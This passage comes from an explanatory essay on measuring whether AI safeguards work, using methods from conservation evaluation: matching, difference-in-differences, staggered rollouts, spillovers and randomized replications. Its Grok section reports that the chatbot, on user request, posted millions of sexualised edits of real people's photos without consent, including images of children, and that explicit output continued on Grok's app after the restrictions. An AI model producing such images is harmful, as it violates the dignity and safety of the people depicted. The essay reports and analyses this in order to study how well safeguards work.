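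Suppose a safeguard has no effect. Each product that gets it causes either 50 or 70 harms per million sessions in a given year, with equal chances, so the long-run average is 60. Each product without it causes either 30 or 50, also with equal chances, so the average is 40. An analyst who matches products on last year's rate can only pair those that had 50 harms per million sessions.

| | Before | After (average) | Change |
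|---|---|---|---|
| Matched products with the safeguard | 50 | 60 | +10 |
| Matched products without it | 50 | 40 | −10 |
| All products with the safeguard | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| All products without it | 40 | 40 | 0 |

The matched comparison gives an effect of 10 − (−10), or +20, so the useless safeguard seems to cause harm. This happens because the matched products with the safeguard had just had a year with less harm than usual, while those without it had just had a year with more. Each group then returned to its own average. Without matching, the estimate is zero, which is correct.

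If the wetlands that governments protect usually hold more birds than unprotected ones, an analyst who matches sites on one year's count will select reserves after a poor year and unprotected sites after a good one. As counts return to their long-run averages, the reserves will seem to increase bird numbers. The error reverses when the treated units have the lower long-run average.

But matching on the earlier outcome is sometimes right. Suppose every product averages 40 harms a year, with either 30 or 50 in any given year, and developers add the useless safeguard only to products that have just had 50. The next year, those products fall to 40 on average, while products that had 30 rise to 40 on average. Difference-in-differences without matching, using the products that had 30 as the comparison group, gives −10 − 10 = −20, a large false benefit. Comparing products that got the safeguard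 with products that also had 50 but did not get it gives the correct answer of zero.

The analyst has to know whether developers reacted to a temporary spike or to a lasting difference. If the difference is lasting, it helps to average the earlier outcome over many years, because products that average 60 will then rarely look like products that average 40. The analyst will find few matches, which is correct when the products really do differ.

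### Changes in level and in slope

A safeguard may work immediately or gradually, and its effect may fade. In another invented example, three chatbots start at 50 harms per million. Two then each get a filter, while the third serves as the comparison and stays at 50.

| Month after the filter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter that improves with use | 50 | 48 | 46 | 44 | 42 | 40 | 45 |
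| Filter that users learn to evade | 40 | 42 | 44 | 46 | 48 | 50 | 45 |

Both filters have an average effect of −5, but after six months one prevents 10 harms per million and the other prevents none. An analyst can distinguish them by estimating the immediate change (the level) separately from the change in trend (the slope):

$$\log E[Y_{it}]=\dots+\delta\,A_tP_i+\gamma\,A_tP_i\,t$$

$A_t$ is 1 after the intervention, $P_i$ is 1 for the treated group and $t$ is the time since the intervention. The dots stand for the terms that describe each group's starting level and trend and the changes common to both. The coefficient $\delta$ is the treated group's extra jump, and $\gamma$ is its extra change in slope. The logarithm makes this a comparison of proportional changes. Estimating a slope takes several measurements both before and after the intervention. The filter that users learn to evade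 would look like a success in any study that stopped after a month.

### Units treated at different dates

Governments create reserves in different years, and AI companies often launch a feature country by country. Economists call this staggered adoption. Baker and colleagues illustrate it with Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Twenty-two states extended it to more adults in 2014, others followed between 2015 and 2023, and ten had not by 2024.

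For years, researchers analysed such data with the regression above, setting $D_{it}$ to 1 from each unit's own starting date. This can give badly wrong answers when effects grow over time. Suppose two products would each cause 100 harms a year without a filter.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product A (filter from year 2) | 100 | 90 | 60 |
| Product B (filter from year 3) | 100 | 100 | 90 |

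The filter reduces harm wherever it is used, by 10 in its first year and 40 in its second, but the regression gives $\beta = +5$, which would mean that the filter increases harm.

The regression gives +5 because it averages two comparisons. From year 1 to year 2, product B has no filter and is a proper comparison for A, which gives an estimate of −10. From year 2 to year 3, B gets its filter and the regression compares it with A, which already has one. B falls by 10 while A falls by 30, which gives −10 + 30 = +20. Roth and colleagues call this use of an already treated unit a "forbidden" comparison.

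The remedy is to choose the comparisons explicitly. For units first treated in period $g$, the effect in a later period $t$ is

$$ATT(g,t)=E[Y_t-Y_{g-1}\mid G=g]-E[Y_t-Y_{g-1}\mid G>t]$$

where $G$ is the period in which a unit starts treatment. The second term includes only units that are still untreated in period $t$. The analyst calculates this for every starting date and period and then averages the results. According to Roth and colleagues, the various methods of this kind usually produce similar answers.

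In the example, the only valid estimate is −10 for product A in year 2. By year 3 both products have the filter, so nobody can tell from these data that A's effect has grown to −40. Similarly, when an AI company completes a rollout within weeks, outsiders can't estimate how the effect changes after that.

Analysts also need to explain why the safeguards started when they did. *Design-based Analysis in Difference-In-Differences Settings with Staggered Adoption* (Athey and Imbens, 2018) shows that if starting dates are random, the standard difference-in-differences estimator is unbiased for a particular weighted average of the effects. But developers rarely pick launch dates at random, and that average may not be the one a regulator wants.

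An analyst also has to decide how to weight the effects being averaged. California was one of the 22 states that expanded Medicaid in 2014, but it had 27.7% of the adults in them. Counting states equally estimates the average effect per state, while counting adults equally estimates the average effect per adult. The same choice arises with AI products if one has a hundred times as many users as another.

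### Many reserves, few counts at each

Wauchope and colleagues combined most of these techniques in the waterbird study discussed earlier. They used data from two long-running surveys, the International Waterbird Census and the Christmas Bird Count, covering 68 countries. Their main analysis used 7,313 of the 27,055 populations, at 864 of the 1,506 protected areas. It spanned the ten years before protection and the ten years after, and included only populations counted in at least seven years of each period.

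The researchers matched each protected population to one unprotected population of the same species. The two sites had to be on the same continent, no more than 500 km apart and in the same category of land use, and the populations had to be either both migratory or both resident. Among the sites that qualified, they chose the one with the smallest Mahalanobis distance from the protected site on pre-protection characteristics such as climate, farming and human population. They discarded candidates whose population trend before protection differed significantly from the protected population's.

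Sites could serve as comparisons until they became reserves themselves. If a government protected a wetland in 2000, the wetland's counts from the 1980s could still be used as data from an unprotected site. The same principle applies when a staggered rollout is analyzed using only units that have not yet been treated as comparisons.

The researchers then estimated the change in level and the change in slope for each pair. They counted protection as positive if either change was significantly positive, even if the other was significantly negative. By this rule, protection helped 27% of populations and harmed 21%. They detected no impact for 48%, and the model failed for the remaining 4%. Most of the populations with no detectable impact were stable or growing.

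Regression to the mean strongly affected the before-after models, which is another reason to distrust them. Some of the 50% disagreement between the control-intervention and BACI results may not reflect bias in either analysis, because the two differed in what they measured. The control-intervention analysis compared only slopes, while a BACI result could also come from a change in level.

Many choices in such an analysis are arbitrary, so Wauchope and colleagues ran theirs 21 times. In the 20 additional versions they varied, among other things, the number of years, the maximum distance between sites (from 100 to 2,500 km) and the strictness of the matching. The number of populations ranged from 235 to 13,901, but the proportions helped, harmed and unaffected stayed similar. Reserves managed for waterbirds or their habitat did better in every version. A large reserve with such management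 was on average about 9 percentage points more likely to have a positive impact than a small one without it, though the estimate ranged from 1 to 25 points across versions.

It is harder to say how much of the mixture of gains and losses is due to protection. If protection did nothing and the models were right, two tests at the 5% level would class roughly 5% of populations as helped and 5% as harmed. The actual shares, 27% and 21%, are far higher. But each result compares one population with only one other. If somebody drained a lake beside the unprotected site soon after protection began, the resulting difference would appear as an effect of the reserve. Such local events probably add to both shares. The generous rule for positive results adds only to the 27%, so the six-point gap is weak evidence that reserves help more often than they harm.

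The researchers describe several limits besides the missing counts from wetlands that lost all their birds. Good matches were easier to find for common species, which may need protection less than rare ones. Most of the data come from Europe, North America and East Asia. A reserve also cannot stop pollution or a dam upstream, so a poor result does not always mean its managers failed.

### Few units observed many times

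AI data often include millions of sessions from only a handful of countries or products. Roth and colleagues recommend calculating standard errors at the level at which the treatment was independently assigned. If a company turns on a filter country by country, that level is the country, regardless of how many people live in each one.

The reason is the one given earlier for accounts: people in one country share its local events. If the resulting changes have variance $\sigma^2$ across countries, then with $G_T$ treated and $G_C$ comparison countries, the variance of the estimate is about

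$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{G_T}+\frac{1}{G_C}\right)+\text{sampling noise}$$

Collecting more sessions reduces only the sampling noise, not the variance from local events. If local events independently add variance $\sigma^2$ to each country's change, they add $1.33\sigma^2$ to the variance of the estimate when there are three treated countries and one comparison country. Adding another 97 treated countries would reduce this only to $1.01\sigma^2$, because the single comparison country would still have its own local events.

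Observing each country for more weeks helps less than it seems to, because a single local event may affect the data for months. Treating 76 weeks from one country as 76 independent observations makes the standard error too small. The usual correction groups observations by country, but it needs many treated and many untreated countries and is unreliable with only four countries.

### An AI writing tool that reached Australia late

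In 2023, for example, the petition website Change.org added a tool that uses an OpenAI model to draft petitions. People in the United States, Britain and Canada got full access at the start of October, and Australians got it in late December. Two employees said internal logistics caused the delay, so it probably had little to do with how well petitions were doing.

*Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2026) used the eleven weeks when other countries had the platform's AI writing tool and Australia did not. Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues collected 1.5 million public petitions and applied the regression with country and week effects, using Australia as the comparison. They left out the preceding six months, when the company was testing the tool on an unknown share of users. Their main analysis ended before Australia got the tool, so it involved no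 forbidden comparisons. The study shows that outsiders can apply the design to an AI rollout, although the tool was a writing feature and not a safeguard.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of access | p-value, grouping by month | p-value, grouping by country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the median petition | +54 words (from 110) | below 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Share with a comment within 30 days | −2.5 points | 0.19 | 0.26 |
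| Share reaching 10 signatures | −5.3 points | 0.001 | 0.07 |

The evidence that the tool changed people's writing is strong. Petitions became more alike and 49% longer. The share of titles containing the word "implement" rose from under 1% to 4–5% in the three countries when they got full access in October, then rose in Australia around when the tool arrived there in December. It is hard to think of another event that would have followed the same timetable.

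The evidence on signatures is weaker. The fall in signatures is highly significant when the researchers group their data by month, but the company assigned access by country, and the fall is not significant when the data are grouped that way. Even that calculation rests on only four countries. A local event in Australia could have caused the whole difference. For example, Australians voted in a national referendum on 14 October 2023, and if it made them more willing to sign petitions, the tool would look worse than it was. The researchers' main conclusion, that they found no sign of better outcomes, does not depend on the fall in signatures being real.

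Corpus and colleagues found that the earlier trends in Australia did not differ significantly from those in the other three countries. They also found no effect when they pretended that the tool had arrived a year earlier. New Zealand and India also got the tool late, but their earlier trends were too different for the main analysis. A synthetic control that included them gave similar results. The researchers did not use difference-in-differences for the number of people writing petitions, because it had followed different trends in the four countries before the tool arrived.

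Australians could already write petitions with ChatGPT and similar products before they got the tool. In the last week before they got it, a classifier labelled 28% of their petitions as AI-written, compared with 68% in the countries with access. The estimates therefore measure the effect of adding this tool where other AI was available, and the effect of AI writing as a whole could be larger. Similarly, if a comparison product already had a weaker filter, an evaluator could underestimate the effect of a new filter relative to having none.

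The researchers also followed people who wrote more than one petition. Among those who gained access to the tool between their first and second petitions, the share of petitions that received a comment within 30 days fell from 40.5% to 35.7%. But second petitions also did worse among people who had the tool both times, and somewhat worse among people who never had it. The researchers attribute the general decline to regression to the mean. They argue that access made it worse, because the decline was significant for people who gained access and not for those who never had it. Their model does not support that argument, because the extra decline among people who gained access was 0.09 on the log-odds scale, with a standard error of 0.12, and could easily be due to chance.

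## When the safeguard also affects the comparison group

Matching, difference-in-differences and synthetic controls all assume that an intervention in one unit does not affect outcomes in the others. Celli, Cerqua and Pellegrini (2026), in *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals*, trace this "no-interference" assumption to work by Cox in 1958 and note that Rubin later built it into the standard theory of causal inference. Economists call an effect that reaches other units a spillover. A filter on one chatbot has a spillover if it sends users to a rival or if the rival copies it. The rival's outcomes then no longer show what would have happened without the filter.

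### Counting the same harm twice

In an invented example, two chatbots each cause 50 harms a month. One gets a safeguard, and its harms fall to 40. The analyst's conclusion depends on how many harms the other chatbot causes after that.

| What happens to the comparison chatbot | Its harms | Difference-in-differences | Real change in total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 → 50 | −10 − 0 = −10 | −10 |
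| The 10 harms move to it | 50 → 60 | −10 − 10 = −20 | 0 |
| Its developer copies the safeguard | 50 → 40 | −10 − (−10) = 0 | −20 |

If the safeguard moves 10 harms from the protected group to the comparison group, it prevents nothing, but the estimate is a reduction of 20 because the analyst counts the same harms as both a fall in the first group and a rise in the second. If the rival serving the comparison group copies the safeguard and harm falls by 10 in each group, the estimate is zero even though total harm has fallen by 20.

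In symbols, suppose both groups would have changed by the same amount $c$ without the safeguard. Let $\tau$ be its average effect on the treated units and $\sigma$ its average spillover onto the comparison units. The estimate is then

$$(c+\tau)-(c+\sigma)=\tau-\sigma$$

In *Difference-in-Differences with Spatial Spillovers*, Butts (2021) states that the error has the opposite sign to the spillover. The change in total harm is a different quantity, $N_T\tau+N_C\sigma$, where $N_T$ and $N_C$ are the numbers of treated and comparison units.

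An analyst can have a nearly unbiased estimate of the effect on the treated chatbot and still be wrong about whether the public is safer. If the 10 harms spread evenly over ten comparison chatbots, each gains only one, and the estimate is −11. That is close to the true effect on the treated chatbot, but the safeguard hasn't prevented any harm overall.

Spillovers also make the effect of a safeguard depend on how many other units have it. Butts distinguishes the effect of changing one place while the others stay the same, which concerns a local policymaker, from the effect of the whole programme, which concerns a national one. When one image generator blocks a harmful request, the user can try another, but has fewer alternatives if all of them block it. A safeguard that achieved little when one company adopted it might therefore achieve much more as a general requirement.

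### Clearing that moves and protection that spreads

A reserve can help or harm the areas around it, and Schleicher and colleagues give an example of each from the sea. Fish that breed in a no-fishing zone swim out and increase the stock in nearby waters, which hides part of the zone's benefit. Boats that used to fish in the zone may also move to nearby waters, which makes the zone look successful even if total fishing has not fallen. Conservationists call this displacement leakage. According to *Reserves in Context*, leakage happens because a reserve reduces the supply of timber or farmland but not the demand for it.

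Fuller, Ondei and colleagues (2019), in *First, do no harm*, calculated deforestation rates in 3,398 protected areas and in the land beside them, and compared both with a baseline from the wider landscape. In 2,575 of the areas, protection seemed to have reduced clearing inside the boundary. The land beside 11.8% of these areas lost forest faster than the baseline, which suggests leakage. The land beside 54.8% lost forest more slowly, so protection seemed to have spread outward. The land beside the rest showed no difference from the baseline.

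A smaller study found leakage much more often. *Deforestation leakage undermines conservation value of tropical and subtropical forest protected areas* (2020) compared 120 protected areas and the 10 km around each with matched unprotected land. In 55 cases, the surrounding ring lost forest faster than both the protected area and the matched land. In 78.2% of those cases, the forest saved inside did not make up for the extra clearing in the ring.

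The choice of baseline may explain part of the disagreement. Land beside a reserve is often as remote as the reserve itself, and an analyst whose baseline doesn't allow for this will mistake the land's low forest loss for protection spreading outward. Matching reduces that problem. But even if rings and matched land lose forest at the same average rate, the ring will lose more about half the time by chance, so 55 cases out of 120 are not strong evidence of leakage unless the differences are too large to be noise.

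If farmers moved to the other side of the boundary, forest loss should peak there. *A Global Analysis of Deforestation in Moist Tropical Forest Protected Areas* found no such peak. The median loss was 0.15% a year just inside the boundary, 0.25% just outside, and up to 0.34% in rings farther away. *A global evaluation of the effectiveness of voluntary REDD+ projects*, which studied projects that pay to keep forests standing, also found no general shift of clearing into the surrounding 10 km. Within five years, clearing had increased around three sites and decreased around two.

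Other results do point to leakage. *The Deforestation Menace* compared protected and unprotected land under similar pressure from nearby clearing, and found that protection worked but appeared to push clearing onto unprotected land. In Madagascar, unpublished work cited in *Impact of protected areas on deforestation in Madagascar from 2000 to 2023* (Ramiandrisoa, Bédécarrats and colleagues, 2026) found that displaced clearing cancelled part of the reserves' benefit. Overall, the evidence suggests that local leakage occurs but is not the usual result, and that analysts have to measure it case by case.

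Studies of the surrounding ring cannot detect long-distance displacement. If a logging company moves to another country, the ring will look unaffected and the estimated effect on the reserve will be about right, but the global benefit will be smaller than the estimate implies. *Time to fix the biodiversity leak* (2025) warns that the damage elsewhere can exceed the local gain if the activity moves somewhere richer in species.

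### Leaving out the ring, or measuring it

The usual precaution is to exclude land near a reserve from the comparison group. *Southeast Asian protected areas are effective in conserving forest cover* (Graham, Geldmann and colleagues, 2021) excluded all land within 10 km of a reserve boundary, because the reserve may partly protect this land or may push loggers onto it. It matched reserves with the remaining land and estimated that reserves lost 3.2% of their forest between 2000 and 2018, compared with 10.3% on matched land.

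Excluding the ring keeps the comparison cleaner, but it also discards the places where displaced harm is most likely to appear. Butts recommends estimating the effect on the ring separately, and Ramiandrisoa and colleagues plan to do this for reserves created in Madagascar between 2002 and 2022. They will divide the surroundings into rings of 0–5, 5–10 and 10–20 km and use land more than 20 km away as the comparison. The regression from the previous section gains one term for each ring:

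$$Y_{it}=\alpha_i+\phi_t+\beta D_{it}+\sum_{j=1}^{3}\gamma_jR_{ijt}+\varepsilon_{it}$$

$R_{ijt}$ is 1 if unit $i$ is unprotected land in ring $j$ and the nearby reserve already exists in period $t$. The coefficient $\beta$ is the effect inside the reserve, and each $\gamma_j$ is the effect on one ring, both measured against the distant land. If $Y$ is forest loss, a positive $\gamma_j$ means leakage and a negative one means that protection has spread. (The formula printed in the Madagascar plan omits the condition that the reserve already exists. Without it, the ring terms never change over time, and the unit effects $\alpha_i$ would absorb them.)

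Small effects in the ring matter because the ring can be much larger than the reserve. A circular reserve with a radius of 10 km covers about 314 square kilometres, and the 10 km ring around it covers about 942, three times as much. If the reserve reduces forest loss by 0.6 percentage points a year, an increase of 0.2 points in the ring cancels the benefit, assuming both areas are equally forested. An analyst could easily dismiss a change that small as noise.

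The method requires the analyst to know how far spillovers reach, but not how they fade with distance. Butts notes that even a boundary set too close will remove most of the bias if the effects weaken with distance. A boundary set too far away leaves fewer comparison units, which makes the estimate less precise.

### Similar neighbours and distant strangers

The units that most resemble a treated unit are often the ones its treatment affects most. Butts illustrates this with Empowerment Zones, poor neighbourhoods in the United States where the federal government gave businesses incentives to locate. One team compared the zones with neighbourhoods that had qualified for funding but not received it, most of them far away, and found significant reductions in poverty. Another team compared them with neighbourhoods within 1,000 feet of a zone and found no significant effect. Both results make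 sense if the zones also helped the areas just outside them.

But a distant comparison may be biased for other reasons. Suppose a reserve prevents 10 hectares of clearing a year. Nearby land would have followed the same trend, but the reserve displaces 4 hectares of clearing onto it, so a near comparison gives an estimate of 14. Distant land receives no displaced clearing, but a new road there adds 3 hectares, so a distant comparison gives 13, which is close to the near estimate but also too high.

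When no unit is free of spillovers, Celli and colleagues suggest using each unit's earlier data to forecast what would have happened to it without the intervention, then comparing the forecast with the outcome. They apply this to car theft in Buenos Aires, where police began guarding certain buildings after a terrorist attack in 1994. The guards could have driven thieves to nearby streets or frightened them away from the whole area, so it is hard to know which streets were unaffected. Forecasting avoids having to pick unaffected streets, but it requires that the past remain a good guide to the future, which they consider more plausible in the short term.

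For AI products, distance means how easily users can switch. Switching to the developer's own app takes a few taps, and switching to a rival's free chatbot takes slightly more effort. A product that can't do the same task won't attract the same users, so it may avoid spillovers, but that difference also makes it a poor match.

*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) studied displacement between websites. On 28 April 2025, the US House of Representatives passed a bill against publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. A week later MrDeepfakes, a notorious site for sexual deepfakes, shut down. The researchers built synthetic controls for the deepfake sections of three other forums from each forum's sections for other sexual material. Over the next 23 weeks, one forum's deepfake section averaged 737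 more posts a week than its synthetic control. The other two forums also had increases, though not in every category.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the activity moved instead of stopping. The size of the increase suggests that this was not the only cause. MrDeepfakes had collected 48,734 posts in seven years, or about 134 a week, so its former users could account for the whole increase on the first forum only if they had become far more active. AI image tools were also improving, which would increase deepfakes without increasing other pornography. Posting on that forum also began to rise in March, before the vote. The study is good evidence that the closure and the bill did not suppress deepfakes on these forums, but weaker evidence about how many posts moved.

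The same events show how copying can bias a comparison. According to Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, AI companies began changing their policies before the bill became law. An analyst who treated those companies as unaffected would underestimate the law's effect.

### Grok's images on X

Most of these problems occur together when developers apply a safeguard at the height of a scandal and users have easy alternatives. Elon Musk's company xAI owns the social network X and the chatbot Grok, which has an account there. Users can reply to a photo and ask Grok to alter it, and Grok posts the result publicly. In December 2025, after xAI introduced image editing, users increasingly asked Grok to undress people in photos without their consent.

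| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | Musk posts a Grok image of himself in a bikini, and requests surge. |
| 8 or 9 January 2026 (accounts differ) | X limits Grok's image generation to paying users. |
| 10–11 January | Indonesia, then Malaysia, blocks Grok. |
| 14 January | X announces wider restrictions for all users, and further blocking in certain countries. |

Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, found that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before 31 December and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, a fourteenfold increase. They conservatively estimated that 41% of the later images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. Using a broader definition that included men and children, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated 65%,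 or about three million. It found 101 sexualised images of children in a sample of 20,000, which implies about 23,000 in total.

*Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) describes the two parts of the 14 January restrictions. X had taken technical measures to stop Grok's account from editing images of real people into revealing clothing for any user, including paying users. X also began geoblocking the generation of images of real people in bikinis, underwear or similar clothing, which means it disabled the feature for users in places where such images are illegal.

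The non-profit AI Forensics sampled Grok's output on X before and after the restrictions. Its report *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that 53% of 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January showed people in minimal attire. By 13–14 January, the share was below 10%. A before-after analyst would report that the restrictions had reduced the share of such images by at least 81%.

The timing doesn't fit that interpretation well, because the share had already fallen by the day X announced its wider restrictions. X may have put the technical measures in place before announcing them, or the earlier limit to paying users may have caused much of the fall. Verified users, roughly those who pay, made 22% of the images before that limit and virtually all of them afterwards. If paying users had always asked for fewer sexualised images, the share would have fallen without any filter. An analyst with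 AI Forensics' data could check this by comparing paying users before and after the limit.

X also acted at a peak, so regression to the mean could account for part of any fall. If the craze had faded and the number of images had returned to its level before 31 December, that number would have fallen by 93% without any safeguard. This problem mainly affects the number of images. AI Forensics took its first sample partly before the surge, so the 53% may not have been a peak, although the craze was for this kind of image and could have raised the figure.

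The share can also understate the improvement on X, because the number of images fell too. If Grok made half as many images and the share of people in minimal attire fell from 53% to 10%, the number of such images fell by about 91%. Conger and colleagues report that the limit to paying users significantly reduced the number of images, but they give no total for the following days. If paying users had made as many images as before and everyone else had stopped, the total would have fallen by 78%. A smaller fall would suggest that some people had subscribed to keep their access, or that subscribers were making more images.

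None of these figures covers images outside X. The restrictions did not extend to Grok's own website and app, where AI Forensics found far more explicit images than on X. Desmarais reports in *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* that the group examined 2,000 user conversations with Grok on 19 January, and an overwhelming majority depicted nudity or sexual activity. Without a similar sample from December, nobody can tell whether people had moved from X to the website and app or had been making such images there all along. The harm may also differ, because Grok's account on X publishes images where the victim and everyone else can see them, while users of the app can keep them private.

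In a later study, *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) examined 50,041 conversations on X between 19 February and 27 March 2026 in which Grok made an image. They found that 2.94–3.05% produced sexualised images of real people that were probably non-consensual, so the problem continued after the restrictions. But this measure is much narrower than "minimal attire", so the 3% is not comparable with the 53% or 10%. Fontana and colleagues also note that they have no comparable data from before January, so the study cannot fill the gap. Since 170 repeat requesters accounted for 56% of the cases, the total could change a great deal if a few people moved to another tool.

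### A better comparison for Grok

The best available design would treat Grok's account on X like a reserve, Grok's website and app as the nearest ring around it, and other companies' image tools as the next ring. The analyst would need daily counts of sexualised images of real people from each, starting well before 31 December. The following counts are invented and are in thousands of images a day.

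| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's account on X | 100 | 10 | −90 |
| Grok's website and app | 40 | 70 | +30 |
| Other companies' tools | 50 | 50 | 0 |

With Grok's website and app as the comparison, the estimate is −90 − 30 = −120, which is impossible because the account was only making 100. With other companies' tools as the comparison, it is −90. If the analyst first adds the account, website and app together, the total falls from 140 to 80, so the estimate is −60. This is the best measure of the restrictions' overall effect, as long as few users went to other companies and the rise on the website and app came from displacement. Mongabay's *Do parks worsen deforestation through leakage* (2008) reports the same principle from two ecologists, who judge a reserve by what happens to the entire landscape.

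Grok's website and app are an appealing comparison because they come from the same developer and receive similar requests. The comparison would be unreliable if users moved there from X, as in the example, or if xAI added restrictions there without announcing them. They were also different from the start, because the website had offered an adult mode since August 2025. If requests there rose suddenly only on the days when X tightened its rules, that would be good evidence that users had moved.

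An analyst could use other image tools to check whether demand for such images was falling everywhere, but Musk's post set off a craze on X in particular. If the other tools had no surge, they would have no decline either, and the analyst would credit the restrictions with the end of the craze. Some users may have moved to these tools, which would make the restrictions look even more effective. Rival developers who saw the scandal may also have tightened their own filters, which would make the restrictions look less effective. The other tools also have safeguards of their own. In a later test described in IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*, Google's Gemini refused one request and fulfilled another.

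Comparing countries would keep the product and the week the same. But X's editing restriction applied everywhere, so no country can serve as a comparison for it. The analyst could estimate only what the geoblocking added, and would need to know which countries X had blocked, which SpaceDaily reported a week later was unclear. A user in a country without the block can also alter a photo of a woman in a country with it, so counting harms by the victim's location would make the block look weaker than counting them by the user's location.

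The government bans in Indonesia and Malaysia have clearer dates. They began three or four days before X's announcement, which leaves a short period for comparing the two countries with their neighbours. Grok images made there would be expected to fall because people had lost access, so the more useful outcome is the use of other image tools. If that use rose in Indonesia and Malaysia but not in similar countries nearby, the difference would estimate how much of the harm moves to other tools when one becomes unavailable. With only two treated countries, though, a local event such as a rival tool's advertising campaign could produce the same rise.

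## Testing the method against randomized experiments

An analyst can match units, subtract earlier differences and allow for displaced harm, and still not know how much bias is left in the estimate. Researchers can find out if a randomized experiment has tested the same intervention. The experiment's result is correct apart from chance error, so they can check whether a non-randomized method gives the same result. They call this test a design replication.

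### Swapping the control group

The researcher starts with an experiment that randomly assigned people or places to a treated group or a control group, and estimates the treatment's effect. They then set the control group aside, find untreated people or places elsewhere, and estimate the effect again using the method being tested.

Write $\Delta_T$ for the change in the treated group, $\Delta_R$ for the change in the randomized control group and $\Delta_C$ for the change in the outside comparison group. A difference-in-differences estimate then differs from the experimental one by

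$$(\Delta_T-\Delta_C)-(\Delta_T-\Delta_R)=\Delta_R-\Delta_C$$

The matched estimate and the experimental estimate use the same treated group, so that group cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. The error is therefore the difference between the changes in two untreated groups, the randomized controls and the matched comparisons. Parallel trends is the assumption that this difference is zero. An ordinary evaluation can't measure the difference because it has no randomized control group.

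The economist Robert LaLonde began this line of work in 1986 with the National Supported Work demonstration, a US job-training programme that had a randomized evaluation. He replaced its control group with people from national surveys and estimated the programme's effect using the standard methods of the time. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (2024) reports that he came to a sharply negative conclusion about those methods' credibility. The paper is less negative about today's methods, concluding that they sometimes recover the experimental answer and that researchers have better tools for judging when they will.

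The result of a matched comparison can depend heavily on small choices. Miranda Montero (2012), in *Essays on Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Policy Design and Evaluation*, recounts that Dehejia and Wahba reanalysed similar data and found that propensity scores could recover the right answer, given detailed information on people's earlier outcomes. Smith and Todd replied that this success depended on the subsample Dehejia and Wahba had picked. Heckman and colleagues had meanwhile proposed three conditions for trusting a matched comparison. The data on both groups should come from the same sources, both groups should face the same economic environment, and the analyst should have many variables that affect both participation and the outcome. A comparison of two AI developers that count harm differently would fail the first condition.

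Later replications covered schooling, poverty programmes, migration and elections. Most of them tested propensity-score matching, and Miranda Montero reports that none found systematic evidence that it can reproduce experimental results. This matters for conservation because about half of the satellite studies of reserves used propensity scores. Shadish and colleagues found a more favourable result. They randomly sent some students into an experiment and let others choose between training in mathematics and in vocabulary. Among the students who chose, regression removed 84–94% of the bias, and propensity-score matching removed 74% on average.

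Governments rarely choose the locations of reserves at random, so evaluators of reserves have to rely on tests like these from other fields. The closest ones concern household water use.

### Letters about water in Georgia

In 2007, during a drought, the water utility in Cobb County, near Atlanta, took part in an experiment with letters to its customers. One letter gave tips for saving water. Another added an appeal to save water and compared each household's use with the county median. About 11,700 households received each letter, and about 71,600 served as randomized controls. The letter with the comparison reduced water use by 353 gallons a month on average, while the tips alone made almost no difference.

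Ferraro and Miranda (2017), in *Panel Data Designs and Estimators as Substitutes for Randomized Controlled Trials*, used this experiment to test difference-in-differences. An earlier version of the study, reported with detailed results in Miranda Montero's dissertation, drew its outside comparison group from the records of 66,849 households in neighbouring Fulton County, which had similar weather, water sources and prices. No household had volunteered for a letter, so selection came only from people's earlier decisions about where to live. The data covered the thirteen months before the letters and the four months after.

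| Estimated change in monthly use, in gallons | Letter with comparison | Tips only |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized experiment | −353 | −6 |
| Household and time effects, no matching | −965 | −618 |
| Same, after matching | −514 | −109 |
| Same, after matching with a caliper | −353 | −3 |

Without matching, the method made the useless letter look almost two-thirds as effective as the good one. A utility might then have chosen the useless letter, which offered tips, because it was cheaper to send.

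As the formula above implies, the error is the same for both letters, −612 gallons, because both estimates use the same two untreated groups. Fulton households used 1,174 gallons a month more in the four summer months than in the previous thirteen months. The estimates imply that Cobb households without a letter increased their use by only about 562 gallons a month, and the analysis counted the whole difference as an effect of the letters.

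Matching removed most of this error. It used Mahalanobis distance on earlier water use, the property's value, age and size, and neighbourhood characteristics such as income and education. A caliper of one standard deviation then discarded about 29% of the matched observations. Miranda Montero explains that matching succeeded because it and household effects remove different kinds of bias. Household effects remove bias from fixed differences between the counties' residents, while matching on earlier water use removes bias from changing differences that had already shown up in people's consumption.

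The agreement in the last row is a little lucky. The matched estimate for the better letter had a standard error of 161 gallons, so it could easily have been off by 100 gallons. When Miranda Montero resampled the households, 73% of the estimates for that letter and 79% of those for the tips letter fell within the experiment's 95% interval. No other combination of methods came close to those rates for both letters. A regression using only the summer after the letters, with every covariate included, had also looked accurate at first, but only 24% and 22% of its resampled estimates fell within the interval.

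Small changes to the successful method could make its estimates wrong. With the same caliper-matched households, a comparison of summer 2007 with summer 2006 alone, adjusted for all the covariates, estimated that the better letter had increased water use by 431 gallons over the summer. The experiment showed a fall of about 1,700 gallons. The caliper changed the estimates a good deal but barely changed the average trends before the letters, so a graph of those trends would have given an analyst little reason to prefer the correct estimate.

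### The same method with another comparison county

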